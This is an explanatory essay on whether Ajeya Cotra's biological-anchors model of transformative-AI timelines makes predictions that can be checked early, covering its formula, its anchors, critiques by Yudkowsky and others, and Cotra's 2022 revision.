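# Whether biological anchors make checkable predictions before transformative AI arrives

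## How the biological-anchors model turns brain estimates into a date

The biological-anchors model forecasts when developers will be able to afford the computation needed to train a transformative AI system. It comes from Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Cotra was then a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, a large foundation that funds work on AI safety. The foundation had asked her when human-level AI would arrive, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a blog essay on the later dispute. Her report ran to more than 200 pages with its appendices and circulated as a draft, and she described its numbers as "very much in flux" in the post that released it, *Draft report on AI timelines*. Whether anyone can check such a forecast before its date arrives depends on which of its inputs people can measure.

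Transformative AI, or TAI, means AI whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Cotra interprets this in economic terms, as a rise in world economic growth from roughly 3% a year to roughly 30%. She thinks a single trained system could cause this if copies of it took over a wide range of jobs, or if it worked as an automated scientist and brought forward some other technology that raises growth.

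Today's AI systems are neural networks, which consist of a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these parameters by repeating the same steps over a huge number of examples: the network produces an output for an example, and an algorithm scores the output and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. Each arithmetic step in this process is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a system's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that led the field when Cotra wrote, took roughly 10^23 FLOP to train.

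In its 2022 summary of the model, Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, gives several reasons to base a forecast on compute. Many of the designs behind modern AI were decades old and became competitive only once researchers had enough computing power to run them at scale. Compute had grown about ten-billion-fold since 2010, while algorithmic efficiency had grown 44-fold since 2012. Compute also has a unit of measurement, unlike ideas or data quality.

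Cotra therefore asks two questions about timing, first how much training compute TAI would need with the methods of 2020, and then in what year a developer could pay for that much. Cotra uses brain estimates only for the first question. The answer to that question, called the compute requirement, is a probability distribution.

### From a brain to a training run

Cotra's estimate for the brain itself draws on an analysis by her colleague Joseph Carlsmith, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* A human brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions through which neurons pass signals, and each carries a signal 0.1 to 2 times per second. Together they carry 10^13 to 2×10^15 signals per second. Cotra's central estimate for the brain is 10^15 FLOP per second.

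Cotra then multiplies by ten, because human designs are probably less efficient than natural ones. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised her, had briefly compared human technologies with their natural counterparts and found that the human versions tend to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy. The result is a model that performs about 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the time the model takes to process as much as a person does in one second, which for reading is three or four words. This unit lets Cotra compare a brain with a machine that may run much faster or slower.

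The next step is to estimate the number of parameters, because networks with more parameters need more training data. Typical networks perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter for each output. A model would have to produce between 0.1 and 10 outputs per second to match the pace of human speech and reactions. Together these ranges imply between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters for a model of the assumed size. Cotra centres her estimate on 3×10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in a brain.

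From there a single formula leads to training compute:

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation per subjective second, and P is the number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of data points the model needs. Its form comes from scaling laws, the relationships researchers have measured between a network's size and the data it requires. In one worked example, Cotra uses K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, so a model with 3×10^14 parameters needs about 6.5×10^14 data points, or roughly two per parameter. H, the effective horizon length, is the length of one data point in subjective seconds.

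### Effective horizon length

The effective horizon length is how much experience, in subjective time, a model must process before one can tell whether a small change to it made it better or worse. A language model that predicts the next word can be scored on every word, so its horizon is about a second or less. A model that works for a subjective year on proving a theorem before it receives a grade has a horizon of a year, so each of its data points takes about 30 million times as much computation as one with a one-second horizon.

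H multiplies the whole result, so the estimate depends heavily on the choice of horizon. With the central values above, a horizon of one second gives 6.5×10^30 FLOP, about nine hours gives 2×10^35, and a year gives 2×10^38. Cotra runs whole probability distributions through the formula instead of single values, and her medians come out somewhat lower. She names the horizon as her biggest source of uncertainty and considers everything from one second to several years plausible.

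Cotra's case for long horizons starts from the fact that machines need far more experience than people to learn. Professional StarCraft players train for a few years, while DeepMind's AlphaStar played the video game for 400,000 subjective years. GPT-3 processed about 3,000 years' worth of reading and was still much less useful than a person in almost any language-based job. A transformative system would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do, and Cotra doubts that researchers can write a learning algorithm that good by hand. They would more likely have to rely on meta-learning, which means training a model to become good at learning new skills. Natural selection did something similar to animal brains, but its feedback, survival and reproduction, came only about once per generation, or every few months or years. If it takes that long to tell which of two similar brains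 learns better, a training run may need data points of similar length.

Cotra takes seriously several things that could shorten the horizon. People can reward a model for steps that they expect to help later. Long chains of reasoning may be divisible into short steps that a model can learn one at a time. Some long-range behaviours may be simple enough to learn from very few examples. OpenAI's system for the game Dota reached strong play with a horizon of about two minutes, although a match lasts about twenty. It managed this largely because its fast tactical play made up for mediocre strategy.

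A calculation in the report shows how strongly the average horizon depends on the mix of training data. Suppose a fraction q of the data has a horizon of one second, the same fraction of the remainder has a horizon ten times longer, and so on up to 32 years. With q at 0.8, the average horizon is about 15 minutes. With q at 0.2, it is 4.4 years, roughly 150,000 times as long, and nobody in 2020 had a measurement that showed which value was closer to the truth. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy reports in his lay summary, *Forecasting transformative AI*, that technical reviewers found this part of the analysis the most contentious, and that some of them thought Cotra had overestimated the compute needed for the important tasks.

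### The six anchors

A biological anchor is an estimate, based on a quantity in nature, of the compute needed to train TAI. Cotra uses six. Three apply the formula above to a brain-sized network, each with a different range of horizon lengths. The other three start from a human lifetime, the human genome and all of animal evolution.

| Anchor | Starting point | Median requirement, FLOP | Weight |
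|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized model, 1 second to 17 minutes per data point | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-sized computation, one parameter per byte of the genome | 3×10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-sized model, 17 minutes to 12 days per data point | 3×10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-sized model, 12 days to 32 years per data point | 10^38 | 15% |
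| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | Requirement above the evolution anchor | not estimated | 10% |

The lifetime anchor multiplies the brain's computing speed by the time it takes to reach age 32. At 10^15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds, the total is 10^24 FLOP. Cotra raises this a thousandfold, partly because existing systems use far more data than a person encounters in a lifetime, and partly because babies seem to be born with useful expectations about faces, objects and language. She still finds the anchor implausible, because it would mean that existing companies could almost afford to build TAI in 2020 and that investors had failed to notice.

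The evolution anchor is at the high end of the range. Nervous systems have existed for about 10^16 seconds. Cotra takes the typical ancestor to be something like a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10^4 FLOP per second, and assumes that 10^21 such creatures were alive at any one time. Multiplying these gives 10^41 FLOP. She regards this as roughly an upper limit, since engineers can surely improve on blind search with noisy signals, but she leaves it unchanged because she may have undercounted elsewhere.

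The genome anchor is based on the idea that evolution searched through genomes rather than all possible large brains, and a human genome holds only about 750 megabytes. If researchers could search a space that compact, they would need far fewer data points, though each would span a year or more. Cotra doubts that anyone could soon design an architecture with so few parameters, because it would perform millions of FLOP per parameter at each step, while ordinary networks perform at most about a hundred. She finds the genome more useful as a hint about how much there is to learn over long horizons.

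Cotra also treats the absence of TAI as evidence about how much compute it requires. AlphaStar, at about 10^23 FLOP, was the largest training run of 2019. She reasons that if that much compute were enough, some company would already have built TAI, or would at least be earning a great deal from something close to it. She therefore rules out every requirement below 10^23 FLOP and discounts those between 10^23 and 10^27, with smaller discounts for higher requirements. This adjustment removes about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, and has little effect on the other anchors.

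Cotra sets the weights on the anchors by judgment. She gives a 90% chance that the amount of computation in the evolution anchor, or less, would be enough to train a transformative model, because existing systems match some animal abilities with a tiny fraction of the computation evolution used. The whole AlphaStar run, for example, used less than evolution did in a second. She gives an 80% chance that the long-horizon anchor's amount or less would be enough, but grants that someone else might say a third. She gives the medium-horizon anchor the most weight because she expects the available shortcuts to reduce a horizon of months to hours or days.

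### From a requirement to a year

The second half of the model contains no biology. It has three inputs: how much a developer will spend on the largest training run, how many FLOP a dollar buys, and how quickly better algorithms reduce the compute that a given level of performance needs. TAI is affordable in year Y when

spending(Y) × FLOP per dollar(Y) × algorithmic gain since 2020(Y) ≥ compute requirement

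The left-hand side of the inequality is the effective compute of the largest feasible training run, which is the number of FLOP that 2020 methods would have needed to get the same result. The affordability date is the first year in which the inequality holds.

Cotra's best guess starts with a $1 billion training run in 2025 at 4×10^17 FLOP per dollar, which buys 4×10^26 FLOP. If algorithmic progress halves compute needs every 2.5 years, methods in 2025 are four times as efficient as in 2020, so the run is equivalent to 1.6×10^27 FLOP in 2020 terms. If TAI requires 10^33, the shortfall is a factor of 625,000, or about 19 doublings. If spending, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency each double every 2.5 years, their product grows eightfold in that time, or one doubling every ten months. The 19 doublings then take about 16 years, and the requirement is met around 2041. By then the run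 would cost about $85 billion, a dollar would buy 3.4×10^19 FLOP, and algorithms would be about 340 times as efficient as in 2020.

Because effective compute doubles steadily, the date is not very sensitive to the biology. An error of a factor of 1,000 in the compute requirement moves it by only about eight years. At the same growth rates, effective compute reaches the lifetime median in 2027 and the evolution median in 2063, a difference of 36 years for medians thirteen orders of magnitude apart in FLOP. Changing the growth rates can move the date by a similar amount. If the compute requirement halved every year instead of every 2.5 years, with nothing else changed, the date in the example would move from 2041 to 2034.

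In Cotra's real model, growth slows over time. Spending doubles every two years at first and slows as it approaches a ceiling of 1% of the largest country's GDP, a level she bases on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years and levels off after rising about a millionfold. Compute requirements halve every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor, and the total reduction is capped at between a hundredfold for the anchors that require the least compute and a hundred-thousandfold for evolution. These limits matter most late in the century. With prices and algorithms both at their limits, a trillion-dollar training run would be equivalent to about 10^41 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which only just reaches the evolution median.

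Algorithmic progress had the weakest support of the model's inputs. The main source was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six image-recognition networks from 2012 to 2019 and found that the compute needed to match the 2012 result had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for TAI because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not at a system nobody has built. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other part of the model. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, quotes that passage and attributes most of the model's error to this input.

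### The 2020 outputs

Cotra applied the rule to the full distribution of requirements and got a probability of about 8% that the compute for TAI would be affordable by 2030 and about 78% by 2100, according to Epoch AI. Rose Hadshar's comparison of the model with the views of forecasting-tournament participants gives the probability for 2050 as about 46%. The probability passes 50% in 2052, and Cotra rounded this median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. The probability can never pass 90%, because she assumes that TAI will not come this century if the requirement lies above the evolution anchor.

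The early figure of 8% depends almost entirely on the low end of the distribution of compute requirements. With the worked example's growth rates, the largest training run in 2030 is equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP in 2020 terms, so the 8% is roughly the total probability from the lifetime and short-horizon anchors that falls below that level.

All these numbers concern the year when someone could afford the training run. TAI itself could come later, since a developer also needs researchers, experiments and, as Karnofsky stresses, a way to give a model an enormous number of attempts at tasks as slow as scientific research. It could also come sooner, if someone finds a cheaper route than training one huge network with the methods of 2020. Cotra expected delays to matter more in the near term, when obstacles such as regulation could hold up an affordable run, and cheaper routes to matter more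 in the long term. She therefore thought her model's probabilities were too high for the early years and too low for the late ones. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, a defence of the model against the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, also distinguishes estimates of compute from an overall view of when TAI will arrive.

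## What the model says before its compute threshold is reached

People can check only part of Cotra's model before a transformative system becomes affordable to train. Anyone can measure the three inputs from one year to the next, but the compute requirement is for a system that nobody has built. The model makes no forecast about the weaker systems that come first, because its formula estimates the compute needed for a transformative system and has no term for what a system trained on a thousandth of that compute could do.

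| Part of the model | When people can check it | What a check can show |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs: spending, FLOP per dollar, algorithmic progress | Every year | Whether effective compute is growing as fast as Cotra forecast |
| Compute requirement | Directly only after TAI exists | How much compute was enough, after conversion to 2020 methods |
| Abilities of weaker systems | Never, because there is no forecast | Nothing, unless someone adds an assumption |

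Training runs can partly test the low end of the model's compute requirement before TAI arrives. Cotra ruled out requirements below 10^23 FLOP because a run of that size had not produced TAI, and the same reasoning applies to larger runs. If a developer uses the equivalent of 10^27 FLOP in 2020 terms and the result falls short of TAI, requirements below 10^27 FLOP become less likely. They remain possible because the developer may have chosen the wrong data or task.

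Even the arrival of TAI would not reveal the compute requirement exactly, because Cotra defines it by the methods of 2020 and the developer would use later ones. To take invented numbers, if a run of 10^28 FLOP produced TAI in 2030, it would be equivalent to 10^30 FLOP with 2020 methods if algorithms had become 100 times as efficient, or 10^32 FLOP if they had become 10,000 times as efficient. It would also remain unclear whether a smaller run would have been enough.

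In 2022 Cotra wrote that she had been "pretty unsure" what her framework implied for progress in the very near term, because she had tied it to estimates of brain computation and not to how impressive existing systems were. To illustrate the difficulty, she asked how good a mouse would be at writing code if people had bred it for that purpose over thousands of years. Natural selection shaped the mouse to find food and escape predators, while developers train an AI model on text or code, so the mouse's abilities are a poor guide to those of a model that performs the same amount of computation. Cotra said she would probably have deferred to experienced forecasters on particular near-term achievements, except for her prediction that cheap meta-learning would not appear.

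### Testing a forecast made of probabilities

Cotra forecast a $1 billion training run in 2025 and a doubling of FLOP per dollar every 2.5 years, and events could have shown either number to be badly wrong within five years. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective lists a common complaint that AI forecasters push the date out to a time when nobody can check it, but this overstates the problem with her model.

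A probabilistic forecast seldom fails outright, though, because it gives most outcomes some chance. An observation can only shift belief between it and a rival forecast. The likelihood ratio measures the size of that shift. It is the probability of the observation under one forecast divided by its probability under the other.

Suppose Cotra's model gives an event a probability of 60% and a rival view gives it 20%. If the event happens, the likelihood ratio is 3 in the model's favour, so someone who had thought the two views equally credible should now favour the model by three to one. If the event does not happen, the ratio is 40% to 80%, and the same person should favour the rival by two to one. If both views had given the event 60%, the ratio would be 1, and the event should not change anyone's mind, however striking it is.

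A ratio of 1 is a serious problem for testing the biological half of the model. Suppose two versions of the model differ only in how much compute TAI requires, with 10^31 FLOP in one and 10^38 in the other. At the growth rates in the worked example above, that compute becomes affordable in about 2035 in the first version and about 2055 in the second. Both versions give the same forecasts for the price of compute in 2026 and the cost of the largest training run in 2030, so ten years of perfect data on prices and spending would not change the odds between them. It is therefore too generous to call the model "testable" without saying which part is.

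Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, invented a Victorian scientist whose forecast has the same problem. The scientist wants to know when people will build ships that travel through space, and notices that the moon already does so. The longest ship in 1858 is about 200 metres long, ship lengths double roughly every 18 years, and the scientist thinks the moon is 350 kilometres across, about a tenth of its true size. The scientist concludes that ships will be as big as the moon, and will therefore travel through space, in 2052. Anyone could have checked the trend each year by measuring the longest ship, but that would not have tested the assumption that a ship can leave the earth once it is big enough.

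Alexander grants that compute, unlike ship length, can partly replace understanding. A researcher who had no idea how to design a mind could in principle rerun evolution on a large enough computer, and better ideas would reduce the compute required. Cotra's term for algorithmic progress represents that reduction, and her dispute with Yudkowsky is mainly about whether it does so well.

### The record of earlier forecasts from biology

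In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used what scientists knew about the retina to estimate that a human brain performs about 10^13 operations per second, and he forecast that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010. They reached it in 2008, but AI with human abilities did not follow. Yudkowsky (2021) opens his case against Cotra with this example in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. The essay is an imaginary conversation between Yudkowsky, several earlier forecasters and Open Philanthropy, so his opponents' answers are his own guesses at what they would say.

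The essay next cites the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who calculated in 2001 that matching a brain takes 2×10^16 operations per second and that a $1,000 computer would reach that speed in 2023. In about 2006, an internet writer whom Yudkowsky does not name added up the computation in all the brains that ever evolved, got about 10^43 operations, and concluded that human-level AI was a long way off. As Yudkowsky tells it, each forecaster believed the previous one had picked the wrong biological quantity. The internet writer replaced the computation needed to run a brain with the computation needed to evolve one, and Cotra replaced that with the computation needed to train a neural network the size of a brain. Yudkowsky thinks the method itself is at fault and that a fourth quantity would do no better.

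Yudkowsky argues that a forecaster in 2020 cannot know how the field will change next, just as Moravec could not in 1988. An obvious defence of Cotra is that Moravec overlooked training, since he counted the computation that a finished mind uses and left out the far larger amount needed to produce it. Yudkowsky replies that there was little training to count in 1988. Programmers wrote a chess program that searched through possible moves, and then they ran it. Nobody knew how to train networks more than a few layers deep, and the practice of spending millions of times as much computation on training as on use came two decades later.

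Some commenters on the essay disputed what Moravec had predicted. The writer Gwern pointed out that Moravec had forecast cheap computers with the power of a brain for the 2020s, and had thought researchers would need them before the real work could start. Paul Christiano found a passage in which Moravec expects 10^13 operations per second from a $10 million supercomputer before 2010 and from a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. He read this as a forecast that powerful AI would come between those dates. Another commenter cited a section of Moravec's book headed "Human equivalence in 40 years", which points to 2028. On that reading, the forecast had not yet failed at the end of 2026.

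Karnofsky defends Moravec even on the less favourable reading. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he compares the 1988 forecast with the common view at the time that human-level AI was nowhere close and not worth thinking about. Karnofsky's own median for TAI was about 2060 when he wrote the reply, and he considers Moravec's guess of 2010 to 2020 impressively good compared with that common view, given how far ahead it was made and that no route to the technology was known. The guess would look better still if TAI came between 2025 and 2040, the range he thinks Yudkowsky's essay implies.

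The record contains few clear failures. Kurzweil's 2023 date was for hardware, the internet writer gave no year, and the one clear miss depends on how one reads Moravec. Moravec's forecast of computing speed was off by only two years over two decades. But a sceptic who thought AI would need a million times more computation than Moravec did could have accepted the same forecast. Its success therefore had a likelihood ratio of 1 between the two views and gave no reason to prefer Moravec's.

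### Whether computation is the right thing to count

Yudkowsky's central argument, which does not depend on the record, is that the date of human-level AI depends on the available computing power, researchers' knowledge of how to build minds, and the computing power needed to build one at a given level of knowledge. He thinks people have good graphs of available computing power but none of the relevant knowledge, and know almost nothing about how knowledge changes the amount of computation needed. The brain shows how much computation evolution needed with its own methods, which he calls a single and not very useful data point.

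Yudkowsky supports this with a comparison to electrical power. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because everyone knows that brains and chips use energy in very different ways. He argues that they also use computation in very different ways, and that comparing their FLOP seems more reasonable only because people know less about how either one turns computation into thought.

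Karnofsky answers by listing what would make him take a forecast based on watts seriously. AI would have to improve steadily as it used more power for computation. It would have to have shown insect-like abilities at about an insect's level of power, and its power use would have to be approaching a human brain's just as it began to succeed at things like vision and speech. There would also have to be no better measure available. He believes all of this holds for computation. His reply is useful because it replaces an argument about analogies with regularities that people can look for. But steady improvement with more compute would show only that compute matters, and it would fit a requirement of 10^31 FLOP as well as one of 10^38.

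Yudkowsky also tries to test the model against the past. If algorithmic progress simply halves the compute needed for a given result every two or three years, then old methods with enough extra compute should match new ones. Researchers should be able to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, using techniques from before 2017 and about twice the compute. They should also be able to play Go at a professional level using 2006 techniques and 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players. He presents both conclusions as absurd. He thinks new methods can do things that old ones could not do with any realistic amount of compute, and that whoever builds human-level AI will probably use a method nobody had thought of in 2020.

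The highest-rated comment on the essay came from Carl Shulman, a researcher who defended the emphasis on compute. He wrote that compute had grown by many orders of magnitude while the human labour going into AI had grown by only a few, and that studies that tried to separate the two mostly found that hardware contributed more. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, asked how this could be right when no realistic amount of compute would turn a 1960s chatbot into GPT-3. Mark Xu, another commenter, suggested that more compute helps each algorithm within a certain range but very little beyond it, and that new algorithms mainly extend this range. In his view, researchers find these algorithms fairly soon after the necessary compute becomes available, so progress follows compute even though the algorithms keep changing.

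Christiano used measurements from computer chess to compare progress in hardware and algorithms. A team could have won the 1995 world computer championship on about a fiftieth of the winner's computing budget with modern algorithms, or on much less than a thousandth with modern hardware and the old algorithms. By this measure, hardware had contributed far more. But algorithms mattered more for reaching the standard of 2015, because the old programs could barely reach it with any amount of hardware.

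The chess results support both sides, and they complicate the claim that people can check the inputs every year. The gain from better algorithms is modest at a level of performance that the old methods could already reach and enormous at one that they could not. TAI is by definition a level that the methods of 2020 had not reached, so a yearly figure for algorithmic progress on some easier task may be a poor guide to progress toward TAI. Kosoy also concluded from Xu's theory that if existing algorithms stop improving before they reach the size of a brain, their successors may need very different amounts of compute. Cotra's three neural-network anchors, which together carry 65% of the weight, would then lose their justification.

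### The demand for near-term predictions

Near the end of the essay, Yudkowsky asks for the kind of evidence that Cotra later admitted she could not give. He argues that timing a new technology is very hard, and that someone who could really do it for AI in 2050 should be able to make bold predictions about the years before. His imaginary Open Philanthropy objects that a wide probability distribution is no great feat of timing and so doesn't oblige anyone to make such predictions. It adds that his own beliefs must imply some median year. He concedes that they do, says he has deliberately not worked it out, and repeats that a model solid enough to produce 2050 should also produce nearer-term predictions.

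The objection Yudkowsky attributes to his opponents is reasonable, within limits. A forecast that spreads its probability over a century makes few specific claims, so nobody should expect it to describe 2025 in detail. For the same reason, events that fit the forecast are only weak evidence for it. Yudkowsky's position has a similar weakness, since a likelihood ratio requires a probability from each side and he declined to give one. Alexander compared adopting Yudkowsky's view to updating towards a black box with "EARLY" written on it.

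Alexander reports that Yudkowsky once gave the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. Suppose someone seriously held that TAI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. Cotra's model gives 8%, if we treat affordability as arrival. TAI by 2030 would then favour the early view by a likelihood ratio of about 6, while no TAI by then would favour the model by about 1.8 (92% to 50%). Early arrival would therefore be fairly strong evidence against Cotra's distribution, but ten years without TAI would be only weak evidence for it.

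Yudkowsky did make one nearer-term prediction. He expected that if developers enlarged GPT-3's exact design to the size of a brain and trained it with existing techniques, it would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. This clearly differs from what Cotra assumed, but developers keep changing their designs and training methods, so nobody is likely to run the experiment he described.

### Thirty years away

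The science-fiction writer Charles Platt observed that people always predict human-level AI about thirty years from when they are writing. Yudkowsky applies this to Cotra, whose 2020 report gave a median estimate of about 2050. He predicts that two years before the end of the world, someone will publish another biology-based estimate that puts AI thirty years away, and that it will be as informative as hers.

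If forecasters settle on thirty years because it sounds reasonable, they will publish the same date whether AI is ten years away or sixty. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the published date provides no evidence about which is true.

Past forecasts fit Platt's rule only loosely. By Alexander's count, Moravec and Kurzweil each forecast a date 22 years away, and Cotra forecast one 32 years away. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge said exactly thirty years in 1993, but he knew of the rule and may have been joking. Matthew Barnett, a commenter, fitted a line to a larger set of forecasts collected by the research group AI Impacts. The line did not match the rule well, and on that line a forecast made in 2020 should have been more than thirty years out. When he removed every prediction later than 2100, a cut he called arbitrary, the match improved and the median forecast was 25 years away.

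Karnofsky adds that people who use Cotra's report reach different estimates. His own median was forty years, but he knew several people who had read the same analysis and arrived at fifteen or less. He also points out that if TAI does come around the middle of the century, "a few decades" will have been a good answer for most of the time that people were giving it.

Yudkowsky suspected that the allowance for algorithmic progress gave Cotra enough freedom to reach a comfortable date. Alexander tested this by changing the model's settings. He gave the lifetime anchor more weight, removed the genome anchor, cut the spending ceiling to a tenth, lowered economic growth, slowed the fall in the price of compute and sped up algorithmic progress. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065. This suggests that no single setting had been tuned to produce 2050, although his changes partly cancelled out,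 because faster algorithmic progress brings the date closer and a lower spending ceiling pushes it back.

A better check is to run the model again in later years. If the thirty-year rule determines the result, the median should move about a year later every year. Yudkowsky's imaginary Open Philanthropy says the method would have pointed to about 2050 in earlier years too. That would count against the rule if true, but it is a reconstruction made with hindsight. A rerun after 2020 avoids this problem, and by 2022 Cotra's own median had moved earlier, to 2040, instead of staying thirty years away. Her successors may still prove Yudkowsky right about the field as a whole.

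### Upper bounds and best guesses

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky's main reply is that critics misread the model's purpose, though he agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard. He thinks it unlikely that anyone will build TAI by the brute-force route whose cost Cotra estimated. He expects narrow AI systems to become useful, attract money and data, and gradually broaden until some combination of them can automate enough of science. He also accepts that compute is probably not the only obstacle. Unlike a climate model, which is meant to include every major factor that could change the temperature, Cotra's model leaves out factors that are almost certain to matter.

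He instead draws a set of loose limits from it. By 2060 developers should be able to afford enormous training runs, and they will have had forty years to solve other problems, so he would be mildly surprised if TAI had not arrived. He would normally translate that into a 60% to 65% probability of TAI by then, but he lowers it to 50% because he thinks the burden of proof is on people who predict something so dramatic. He also says how far someone could depart from each figure before he stopped understanding their reasons.

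| TAI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he finds understandable |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33% to 90% |

A single fact can refute an upper bound on when TAI will arrive, but nobody can observe that fact until the bound's date has passed. If 2060 passes without TAI, for example, anyone who was sure of TAI by 2060 was wrong. An early arrival barely tests the bound, because TAI in 2030 would be equally consistent with a limit of 2060 and a limit of 2200. To tell the two apart, one would have to compare how much probability each forecaster's full distribution had put on the years around 2030.

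An upper bound on compute has the same drawback. The claim that 3×10^34 FLOP, the median of the medium-horizon anchor, is enough to train transformative AI can be proved wrong only after a developer has used that much and failed. At the growth rates in the worked example, this cannot happen before about 2045. Success with less compute would not contradict the claim.

Karnofsky judges that TAI by 2036 is possible but should not be the default expectation, and events will test this part of his view soonest. It is also the part that the brain estimates support least, because they give reason to think that some large amount of compute would be enough but cannot show that a smaller amount would fail. His case against an early date rests largely on other considerations, such as the time it may take to assemble training data. He would also have found forecasts of 10% and 50% both reasonable, though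 TAI arriving by 2036 would favor the second over the first by a factor of five.

Cotra saw reasons to think her probabilities were too low and others to think they were too high, and she decided to treat the result as "a rough central estimate". A further risk is that a defender could call the model an upper bound if TAI came early and a best guess if it came on time. Evidence can fairly test the model only if people choose between these interpretations beforehand.

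Yudkowsky also rejects the upper bound, because it assumes that a large enough network trained in roughly the current way would work at all, which he considers probably false. Karnofsky thinks a design close to GPT's, with decades of further innovation, is probably good enough. *A review of the bio anchors report*, a prize-winning 2022 essay, raises a related problem for the evolution anchor. To repeat evolution's search, researchers would need to define a set of possible designs that contains a good one and that they can search efficiently. Nobody knows how to do this, so the amount of computation in evolution may not be a safe upper limit.

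Yudkowsky's imaginary opponents object that if the compute estimate is not an upper bound, because the method might fail, then he cannot also call it predictably too high. He admits that "there's some justice to that" and separates his two claims. He thinks the biological estimate is very weak evidence of when AI will come, and he expects AI earlier for his own, unrelated reasons. Karnofsky concedes that nothing in Cotra's model should change the minds of people who already expect TAI soon for such reasons. On this reading, the two men disagree less about the model than the length of their exchange suggests. In 2026, Alexander judged that events had partly vindicated both.

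### Moore's law and the mixture of anchors

Another critic, the pseudonymous AI blogger Nostalgebraist, thinks the biology hardly matters. In Astral Codex Ten's summary, Nostalgebraist argued that the whole model is a wrapper around the assumption that Moore's law, the long-standing exponential fall in the price of computing power, will continue. If it continues for long enough, developers will be able to afford any compute requirement, even a rerun of evolution. Nostalgebraist also complained that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong things, and gave her thinly sourced forecast of algorithmic progress as an example.

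Alexander replies that every forecast has background assumptions, such as that no meteor will hit the earth, and that a calculation can still be useful if one grants them. This is true but does not fully answer the objection, which is about how much the anchors add to the forecast. In the worked example, if effective compute doubled every five months instead of every ten, the date when the required compute becomes affordable would move about as far as it would with a thousandfold error in the requirement.

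Nostalgebraist meant this as a criticism, but it makes the model easier to test. If the date depends so heavily on the growth of effective compute, yearly measurements of prices, spending and algorithms can test much of what determines the forecast, though not the brain estimates. The compute requirement still matters when the anchors being compared are far apart, as the short-horizon and evolution anchors are.

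In a review of the draft from April 2020, the researcher David Roodman objected that Cotra combines her anchors by taking a weighted average of distributions that contradict one another. He argued that if the distributions are all uncertain measurements of the same quantity, she should multiply them together and rescale the result, which favours values that are plausible under all of them.

The two procedures can give very different answers. In an invented example, one anchor's estimate of the requirement is centered on 10^28 FLOP and another's on 10^38, each with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. The average has a peak at each of these values, with very little probability between them. The product has a single peak at 10^33, which is unlikely under either anchor. If the true requirement is 10^33, the product assigned it about 30 times as much probability as the average did,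 but if it is 10^28, the average assigned it about 180 times as much as the product.

Multiplication makes a bolder forecast, which evidence could confirm or undermine sooner, but it is right only if the anchors all measure the same thing. Readers of Roodman's review replied that the anchors are rival hypotheses about what the first transformative system will be like. That system cannot have both a short and a long effective horizon, so it makes sense to give each possibility a probability and add them up. This seems the better reading of Cotra's neural-network anchors. Roodman himself preferred a single framework with two levels of training, in which a training run corresponds to one animal's learning and researchers' search for better designs corresponds to evolution.

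Because Cotra averages over several anchors, evidence will seldom refute the model as a whole. A large training run that falls short of TAI shifts probability from the anchors with lower compute estimates to the others. At the growth rates of the worked example, the largest run will have passed the medians of both the lifetime and short-horizon anchors by about 2035. Those two anchors together have a quarter of the weight, so most of Cotra's distribution would remain even if 2035 ended without TAI.

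## What changed Cotra's forecast in 2022

In August 2022, about two years after finishing most of the work on her report, Cotra published a new forecast that moved her median date for TAI from about 2050 to about 2040. Only events can test a forecast, and because she listed her reasons roughly in order of importance, readers can see how much of the change came from events and how much from further thought.

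| | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| TAI by 2030 | about 8% | about 15% |
| TAI by 2036 | 15% | 35% |
| TAI by 2050 | 50% | 60% |
| Median | about 2050 | about 2040 |

The 2020 figures come from the model and the 2022 figures are Cotra's personal estimates, though she says the model's numbers were close to her own view in 2020. The 8% is the probability that TAI would be affordable, not that it would arrive. She singles out 2036 because Karnofsky claimed in 2016 that TAI had more than a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years.

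### The size of the update

Cotra expresses the change for 2036 as a likelihood ratio. She turns each probability into odds, the chance that TAI arrives by 2036 divided by the chance that it does not, and divides the new odds by the old:

(0.35 / 0.65) / (0.15 / 0.85) = 3.05

By Cotra's account, what she had learned since 2020 was about three times as likely if TAI arrives by 2036 as if it does not. Of 100 futures consistent with what she knew in 2020, 15 would have TAI by 2036 and 85 would not. Evidence this strong could rule out about 57 of the 85 and none of the 15. TAI would then arrive by 2036 in 15 of the remaining 43 futures, or 35%.

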